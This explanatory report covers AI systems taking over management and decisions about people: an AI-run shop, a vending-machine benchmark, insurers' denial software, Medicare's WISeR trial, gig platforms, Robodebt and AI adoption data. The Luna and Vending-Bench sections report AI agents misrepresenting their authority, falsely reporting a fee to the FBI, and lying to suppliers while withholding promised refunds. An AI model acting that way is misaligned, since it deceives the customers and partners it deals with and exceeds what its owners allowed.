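Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but also told employees not to worry about being late. An Andon Labs employee eventually asked Luna to look up its policy, and Luna recommended a formal warning. The Andon Labs employee then listed further problems and asked Luna to consider whether "this is really the right fit", which Petersson admits was a leading question. Luna recommended dismissal only after that. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried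 it out, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

Luna was the boss in name, but the person asking the questions largely determined the outcome. Luna is also the shop's owner only in name. Andon Market's website calls it San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique", in a text signed "Luna, Owner", but Luna legally owns nothing and employs nobody. Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff on guaranteed pay. It also opened the bank account and approves significant purchases, according to NBC News. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna once claimed to have signed the lease itself, although the law required a human to sign.

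Luna makes most of the daily decisions. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day and asking "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. A human shop manager who reports to an owner works much the same way.

### Vending-Bench

A shop can fail because of its location or its products, whoever manages it. Vending-Bench, a simulation that Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025, can test many models on the same business, several times each. The model starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 to run a vending machine. It has to find products, email simulated suppliers, restock and set prices. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the model's cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

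In the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried it made $844. But Claude's worst run ended with less than the original $500. In one failed run, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, couldn't restock, and decided to close the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. Breakdowns like this did not cluster around the time the context window filled up, so forgetting can't fully explain them. An agent can make a small mistake about its situation and may then act on it for the rest of the run.

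A harder version followed in November 2025. It lasts a simulated year, includes suppliers that overcharge or deliver late, and uses the final bank balance as the score. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led at first with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Several stronger models have come out since then.

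Higher profits have come with worse conduct. Republic World reports that an agent in the vending simulation promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. The agents in the real shops, by contrast, were mostly too eager to please. Petersson told *Time* that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless in pursuing goals. That could stop Claudius from handing out discounts, but if it also led an agent to withhold promised refunds, the owner of a real shop would be liable for them.

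### Companies that cut managers

Large companies could also hand management to AI gradually, by letting it do the reporting and coordination that occupies middle managers. Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, is the best-known example. In February 2026 Dorsey told shareholders that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, because smaller teams using AI tools could do more. A few weeks later he and the investor Roelof Botha argued in an essay, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, that middle managers exist mainly to pass information up and down, and that an AI system with a constantly updated picture of the company could do this instead. Under their plan, most people at Block would do specialist work or take charge of a particular problem for a time, and the remaining managers would also do hands-on work.

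Block did cut the jobs, but the essay describes a plan, and neither document measures how many decisions AI had taken over from managers. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, and Dorsey has acknowledged that it hired too many people during the pandemic, so it might have made large cuts even without AI. Companies also remove layers of management for other reasons. When Amazon cut about 14,000 office jobs in October 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and blamed the layers that had built up as the company grew.

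Better evidence for Block's claim would be a record of which decisions its software makes, how often people change them, and whether projects now finish sooner. Without that record, it is hard to tell whether a company that credits AI for its job cuts is giving investors a more attractive reason than overhiring.

Tests of paid work independently check whether AI could do the jobs of the people who leave. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in October 2025, uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional about 11 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

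Manus, the best agent at launch, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Common failings included poor quality, missing parts and files that did not open. This result is a year old and doesn't show how well current models perform. The index also excludes work that requires talking to the client, which is a large part of what managers do.

### Why a machine can't be a director

A company's directors are responsible for its management and can hire and dismiss the chief executive. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, every director must be a natural person, meaning a human. German law requires the same of management board members. Britain allows a company to be a director of another company, but at least one director must be human, and an AI system does not qualify as a company.

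The rule follows from directors' legal duties. Directors of British companies must promote the success of the company, exercise independent judgement, avoid conflicts of interest, and use reasonable care, skill and diligence. A court can order a director who breaches these duties to pay compensation, or ban them from running companies. An AI has no money to pay compensation, and banning one copy would have little effect if the company could start another.

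There may be ways around the rule. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that in parts of the United States, a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Courts might not accept this. A simpler way is to keep human directors who always do what the machine recommends. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board. VITAL had no legal seat, but the human directors agreed not to invest unless it concurred.

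If a director always followed an AI's advice, the AI would in effect be making the director's decisions. The law discourages this only weakly. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers and on suitable experts, but whether an AI's advice qualifies is unsettled. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. But the state then allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for this kind of carelessness, and most large companies have done so.

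Outsiders would also struggle to tell a careful director from a passive one, because if the AI's proposals are good, both approve nearly all of them. A company could test its directors by occasionally slipping a seriously flawed proposal into the board's papers and seeing whether anyone objects.

### Whether competition favours AI managers

The argument that competition will push companies towards AI managers starts with cost. Anthropic points out that AI only has to match people at a lower price for companies to adopt it, even if it isn't perfect. According to Business Today, Andon Labs' founders go further and think that keeping humans in the loop is an illusion and won't work at scale.

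Their view is most plausible where people and AI often disagree and the AI is usually right. Suppose a director overrules an AI 100 times a year and is right 40 times. The AI's choice would have been better the other 60 times. If every decision mattered equally, a rival that stopped overruling its AI would make 20 more good decisions a year, and investors might question whether the company still needed the director.

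Companies seldom find out which choice would have been better. An acquisition happens once, its results take years to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened without it. Decisions about prices and how much stock to order are much easier to judge, because a retailer can let AI manage half its branches and compare them with the rest. Competition should therefore favour AI sooner in routine decisions than in those made by the board.

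A large company would also save more by replacing its middle managers with AI than by replacing its directors. It might employ thousands of middle managers but only about ten directors, whose fees hardly affect its profits. It has little financial reason to drop its board, and it needs people who can sign documents and appear in court.

The danger of large mistakes should also make companies slower to put AI in charge. A trick that works on one copy of an AI may work in every branch on the same day, whereas a human manager who falls for it loses money at only one branch. Anthropic warns that agents based on similar models could go wrong together and cause cascading problems. Insurers and lenders have reason to demand human approval for large payments, much as Andon Labs does with Luna.

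Such approval may mean less as AI takes over the levels below. A director now learns about the business from managers who disagree with each other, and some of them will mention a problem the chief executive left out. If AI does most of the managers' work, the proposal, the figures supporting it and the report on last year's results could all come from the same model.

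## Software that already decides about people

Software much simpler than the agents running shops and cafés has had more power over people's lives. Insurers have used software that compares a patient with earlier patients when deciding who gets care. Delivery platforms have used software that ranks couriers by how often they cancel when deciding who gets work, and governments have used software that divides a year's income by 26 when deciding who gets benefits. The software's actual authority depends on who can overrule it and how often they do.

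### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

About half of people on Medicare, most of whom are over 65, have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owns naviHealth, which reviews whether patients leaving hospital should get care in a nursing facility, and for how long. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

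Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth used software called nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage.

The company denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, can approve a longer stay but can't deny one. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software's estimate to plan the patient's discharge and help choose the date of the next review.

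Even on this account, nH Predict has some influence, because patients can lose their coverage at a review and a short estimate may expose them to that risk sooner. The software would have much more authority if managers told staff to make stays match its estimates. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers did so, and that internal documents set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The goal may have applied to an average over many patients, but it would still have left coordinators little room for their own judgement.

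No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its staff (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the source code. In August the two sides were still arguing over the scope of the case (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

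### What successful appeals can prove

The lawsuit alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of those who did won. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so the 90% figure can't be applied to all denials. Social media posts have misreported it as the software's "90% error rate".

Official figures on a related kind of decision give a better idea of how often appeals correct mistakes. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, examined requests for admission to nursing facilities at 19 insurers. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, or about 17% of all denials. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least that share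 of denials was wrong. The true share could be far higher, because nobody reconsidered the 82% that were not appealed.

The contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that did the work themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. That figure is from June 2024, and UnitedHealth says care coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, though critics often cite the figure against the software. If that is true, people made the bad denials without using nH Predict, and the 97% is a reason to doubt the company's human reviewers, who are the main safeguard it cites in the lawsuit.

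The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once the company began using the contractor naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. Because both were introduced together, the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

Most doctors treating patients in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, have not had to ask permission before a procedure. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, began Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), a six-year trial in six states. Technology companies use AI to help them review requests to provide 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain.

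GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, describes how the review works. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, either from the technology company or through the contractor that normally processes Medicare's bills. The contractor will generally pay if the company approves and will deny the claim if the company refuses. A doctor who skips the request has to go through the same company's review after treating the patient and before getting paid. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can appeal against a denied claim.

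CMS says that a licensed clinician, not software, must make the final decision to refuse. But the clinician works for or with the technology company, and the Medicare contractor follows the company's decision. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* reports GAO's conclusion that the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims to the companies. The trial first delegates decisions to a company, which then decides how much to delegate to its software.

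The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. They earn nothing for a denial that a patient overturns on appeal, which gives them some reason to be careful. Records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS show that a poor score for speed and accuracy cuts their payments by only 5–10%. A company that lost 10% could make up the loss by increasing the total value of its denials by about 11%, provided the added denials weren't overturned.

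Within three months, CMS had sent warnings or demands for information to four of the six companies.

| Company and state | Problems in the records |
|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter on 6 February, some of them for 23 days |
| Zyter, Arizona | By late February, CMS had learned that the company had sent no decision letters |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Doctors received blank or incomplete letters, and the company denied more requests than it approved |
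| Innovaccer, Ohio | The online portal missed an extended deadline of 5 February |

Many of these problems were ordinary administrative failures. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until it had finished its software, yet some doctors in Ohio complained in March of waiting over a month. For a patient in pain, a letter that a company failed to send can matter as much as a refusal by an algorithm. But we can learn little from the complaints about how well the AI judges medical need, and the companies have not disclosed how their systems work.

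The trial has changed what patients receive. From January to June, steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to states outside the trial, and use of the other covered services fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, one of the two researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the drop may also be due to doctors who never requested authorization because of the paperwork. In those cases, neither AI nor a reviewing clinician made a decision about the patient.

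CMS can require a company to submit a corrective plan or withhold payment, as it threatened to do with Innovaccer. Congress could end the trial. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, and the next chance to cut off its funding is the spending bill due by 11 December.

### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

Several states have passed laws limiting AI's role in decisions to deny care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified clinician to deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer may use AI in the review, but the AI must account for the patient's own history and can't rely only on group data. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement. Texas went further in 2025 and barred reviewers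 from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part.

These laws don't cover many of the patients in the disputes above. States generally can't regulate how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions, because federal law overrides state law, as it did for most of the claims in the Lokken case. States also can't regulate the coverage of most large employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. A federal rule does require Medicare plans to base decisions on the individual patient. According to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, this means AI should not be the sole basis for a denial.

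A clinician can satisfy the wording of some of these laws without giving a case much thought. Plaintiffs in a suit against Cigna, another large insurer, allege that a system called PxDx let its doctors deny claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. At that speed, a doctor would formally have made every decision without anyone reading the patient's file. Cigna disputes the allegations and describes PxDx as simple software that matches billing codes. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked a court to let them represent 3 million people.

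### Working for an app

Ride-hailing and delivery companies delegate far more to software than insurers do. Their apps make the daily decisions that a shift manager would make elsewhere. Uber's matching system collects ride requests for a few seconds, estimates how long each nearby driver would take to reach each passenger, and looks for the pairings that keep overall waiting times lowest. A driver can lose a passenger round the corner because a different set of pairings saves more time. Nobody at Uber could make these choices that quickly, so drivers can't realistically ask a person to approve each one.

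Software also sets pay. Uber used to pay British drivers by time and distance, but in 2023 it began pricing each trip with a formula drivers can't see. Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers and found that Uber's typical share of the fare rose from 25% to 29% after the change. A driver who thinks an offer is too low can refuse the trip but has no one to negotiate with.

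Even a crude score can determine who gets work. In Italy, Deliveroo used to rank its couriers on how reliably they turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at busy times. Those with high scores could book the next week's shifts first. In December 2020, a court in Bologna found this discriminatory because couriers lost points for missing a shift even if they were ill or on strike. The software's designers had chosen not to take the reasons for absences into account. Deliveroo had stopped using the booking system by the time of the ruling.

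Suspension is the most serious of these decisions, since a driver without an account has no work. In 2021 Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier in Britain, lost his Uber Eats account after the company told him that the photographs he took to log in didn't match his profile. He sued for discrimination, and Uber settled in 2024. The company denied that facial recognition was the reason he lost his account and said its checks included "robust human review", a claim the settlement left untested.

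### The Dutch rulings on Uber and Ola

Judges in Amsterdam examined what human review at Uber involved. European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Several drivers argued that Uber had broken this rule when its fraud detection led to their accounts being closed. Uber replied that members of a specialist risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

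In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's decisions about drivers accused of wrongdoing as automated, even though a team of employees had taken part in them. Uber had not shown that the team had the knowledge and the power to change the outcome, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers. The court described the human involvement as little more than symbolic.

In parallel cases against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court extended this reasoning to everyday management. It ordered both companies to explain how their systems assigned rides and scored drivers for probable fraud, and ordered Uber to explain how it set fares. The companies had argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help people cheat. The court thought the companies had to give drivers enough information to understand and challenge the decisions, but not necessarily the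 full algorithm.

The rulings took years to get and helped only a few people directly. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. A driver who loses a week's work over a false match is unlikely to start such a case.

### Rules on automated dismissal

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to let workers challenge software's decisions without having to sue. It requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. A company must also explain decisions that its software makes or supports. If the company suspends someone or refuses to pay them, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the company must answer within two weeks and correct any decision that infringed the worker's rights.

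The directive also requires companies to give reviewers training and the authority to override the software, and forbids dismissing or punishing them for using that authority. These rules address the problem in the Amsterdam case. They would also forbid a platform from disciplining reviewers for departing from a prediction, as naviHealth allegedly did with its coordinators. Companies must assess the effects of their systems at least every two years.

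Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a state has done so. A courier in a country that missed the deadline therefore generally can't sue a platform for breaking the directive, but can still use data protection law.

California adopted a law on dismissals decided only by AI in September 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, arguing that its restrictions were too broad and its notice requirements unfocused. Limiting a law to decisions made only by AI addresses the complaint about breadth, but it gives employers a reason to add a person who approves whatever the software recommends. Courts would then have to decide, as the Dutch judges did, how much that person contributed to the decision.

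### Robodebt

In a scheme that people called Robodebt, the Australian government gave even more authority to a program that did little more than division. People claiming unemployment benefit had to report their income every fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's income, but the tax office recorded income by the year. From 2015 the government compared the two sets of records to find people who had earned more than they reported, and from 2016 it automated most of the process. If a person didn't explain a discrepancy, or could no longer find the payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

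Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job and claims benefit for the other half. They honestly report no income while on benefit. The tax office has a record of 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. Dividing this by the 26 fortnights in a year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit.

Under the rules for a single person at the time, the first A$104 of income in a fortnight did not affect the payment. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar from there to A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 would therefore have reduced it by

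0.5 × (254 − 104) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 254) = A$522.60,

which was almost the whole benefit. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$6,793.80. The software also credited the person with A$1,000 too little in each of the working fortnights, but that error didn't cancel the first, because they had claimed nothing in those fortnights. Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose income was steady, and people who move in and out of work are the least likely to have one.

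Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask an employer for the missing records. At its peak, the new system sent about 20,000 letters a week. The government had made checking cheaper by requiring each recipient to disprove the calculation, sometimes with payslips several years old.

The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from around 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Robodebt could do this much damage because officials treated its output as proof of a debt. A more intelligent program might have detected that the income stopped when the benefit began, but any clerk who looked at the file would have seen this too.

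Several people had the authority to stop the scheme. A government department received legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not fit the social security law. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It accepted each ruling only for the person concerned, and so avoided a public judgment that would have applied to everyone. The scheme did not stop relying on averages until November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

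In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the families of young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The commission mainly blamed ministers and senior officials, who had ignored or hidden the legal problem, and found that officials had misled the Ombudsman when he investigated. The government has refunded the money and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

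Under Robodebt, ministers still controlled the Australian benefits system in the sense that they chose its aims. They wanted savings, and they could have switched the software off on any day in those years. The people who received the letters could not switch it off, and from their side its authority was nearly complete.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania gave an AI system a minister's title before it had any decisions to make. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the system, Diella, which has the face and voice of an actress, as the minister for public procurement. He promised that it would gradually take over awarding public contracts and free them of corruption. News outlets around the world reported that an AI had joined a government.

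Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people find services and get official documents. The decree that promoted it made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so he kept the legal authority. In the months after the appointment, the government did not identify any contract that Diella had awarded. The only decisions it is known to make are about which form or document a citizen needs.

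If Diella begins to score bids, people will still have to choose the criteria, enter the data and maintain the software, and any of them could take a bribe. In December 2025 prosecutors had the heads of the state agency that built Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Even if the software scored bids fairly, such officials could still write a tender that only one company could win.

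### Whether reviewers correct software

From 2014, Poland's job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on their answers to 24 questions. The group determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. If the software put 5% of people in the wrong group, and every change was right, staff would have corrected about one mistake in nine. Staff had little time for each person and worried that supervisors would ask them to justify a change. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

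People who rarely change a program's outputs aren't necessarily approving them by habit, and the same is true of company directors who approve nearly everything. Researchers can find out only when they know which outputs were wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied such a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. In a 2020 paper, they reported that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it. The workers had information about the family that let them notice when a score made no sense.

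The Texas part of WISeR also suggests that review can matter. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests there are approved on first submission, and 84% after review by a physician at Cohere Health, the company in charge. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that did not pass at first. If the AI's job was only to pass the easy cases and leave the rest to physicians, they may not have been disagreeing with it. But they evidently didn't treat a failure to pass as a reason to refuse.

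TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics of WISeR argue clinicians with heavy workloads will defer to the AI anyway. The experimental evidence is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments on public-sector decisions and found that people did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. But in the experiments with readers of scans, wrong suggestions did mislead the readers.

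The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also thinks such policies can make matters worse by giving officials an excuse to use flawed software and letting them blame junior staff when it fails. Green would require agencies to show, before they use the software, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. For Robodebt, that test would have required little more than a few dozen old files in which staff already knew each person's fortnightly earnings.

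## How fast work is passing to AI

About a quarter of American businesses used AI in the autumn of 2026, so most employers had not yet reached adoption, the fourth of the five steps. The figure comes from a survey that the US Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026. In health care and social assistance, it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%. If the national share kept rising by the same number of points each month, half of businesses would use AI by late 2029.

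Older Census figures are much lower mainly because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a false sudden jump in AI use.

Most businesses are very small, so the share of firms using AI is lower than the share of people who work at those firms. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, the 18% of firms that used AI last winter employed 32% of workers. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) puts the latest average rate of AI use among firms with at least 250 employees at 40.7%.

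A firm can count as using AI while using it very little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Among small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had built it fully into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

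Large companies have gone further. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that the effect on company-wide financial results still lags behind adoption. Scaling may involve only one department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives McKinsey's figures by business function, which range from 12% of respondents scaling agents in IT to 3% in manufacturing.

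Businesses have predicted their own adoption of AI fairly well, but they have predicted job losses from it much less accurately. Last winter they expected 22% of firms to be using AI within six months, and in July 22% were. In McKinsey's survey, about twice as many respondents had expected AI to shrink their workforce over the past year as now report that it did.

### From code to finished software

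AI's effect on output is easiest to measure in software, because programmers leave a record of every change they make. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have been added to the main code, normally after colleagues review them.

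By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Only part of that increase came from AI. He et al. compared developers who took up AI with coworkers whose use had not changed in the same months, and their main estimate of the gain is 1.46 times. Developers gained only about 12% when they first adopted the tools, and the rest came with months of use.

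The company was a close to ideal setting because it put no limit on how much AI its developers could use, but the benefit still depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. Many hospitals, banks and public offices run on software written long before 2022.

The extra work then left each reviewer with twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, that measure would not detect code that works today but is hard to maintain in three years.

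Turning a pull request into a product takes more work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured what happened at each stage of development once the developers adopted AI tools, including agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
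| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by treating each stage as a combination of two inputs, the output of the previous stage and new human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. They estimate it at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the people who decide whether that code is any good.

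For a single stage in which the two inputs start out equally important, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of

(½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where x is the code coming in, h is the human effort, and both start at 1. If AI raises x to 2.8 and people do no more than before, output rises by 24%. If AI raised x without limit, output would rise by only 26%. Doubling the human effort as well as raising x to 2.8 would bring output to about 2.3 times its old level. Better code-writing is therefore worth almost nothing at such a stage until the company adds reviewers or AI takes over part of the reviewing, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

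Customers are another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that since mid-2025, more new apps have appeared in most of the four large app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of them. The additional apps may be bad, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which already has users waiting for it.

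### Jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined AI's effect on employment using American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It found no widespread job losses up to June 2026. Employment had grown by about 4% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks a language model could do or help with. Average growth across the sample was 6%.

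Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore put the gap at 19% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from 15% a year earlier. The gap grew mostly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because they dismissed them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

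This age group made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample when ChatGPT came out, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. So a steep fall in their jobs barely shows in total employment. The lab's monthly update for October still found the gap concentrated among the youngest workers, with faint signs of a similar pattern up to age 34.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the difference between exposed and less exposed occupations also began before ChatGPT.

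Remote work is the main rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when colleagues work from home, so employers prefer people who already know the job. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. The rank correlation between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. A study that measures only exposure to AI could easily attribute the effect of remote work to AI.

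Lambert and Schindler compared the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated each effect separately, the predicted fall in the junior share of hires by 2025 was about five percentage points larger in occupations with high exposure than in those with low exposure. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The Harvard economist David Deming adds in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the junior share began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

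Remote work probably explains how the decline began. It is a weaker explanation for why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, since the main shift to working from home happened in 2020 and 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that the gap persists when they control for remote work. But they measure the number of young people in work, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires, with data that stop in 2025. Lambert and Schindler also say that their results don't rule out large effects of AI. Remote work and AI could both contribute, because a junior job is easier to hand to a machine once a company has broken it up into written tasks for someone at home.

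Unemployment figures give less support to the idea that AI is the cause. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a New York Fed analysis that found AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, notes in *Class of 2026* (2026) that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are less likely to do work that AI can do. A weak job market could be hurting both groups. AI could still have an additional effect on graduates, but a graduate's failure to find a job is poor evidence of one.

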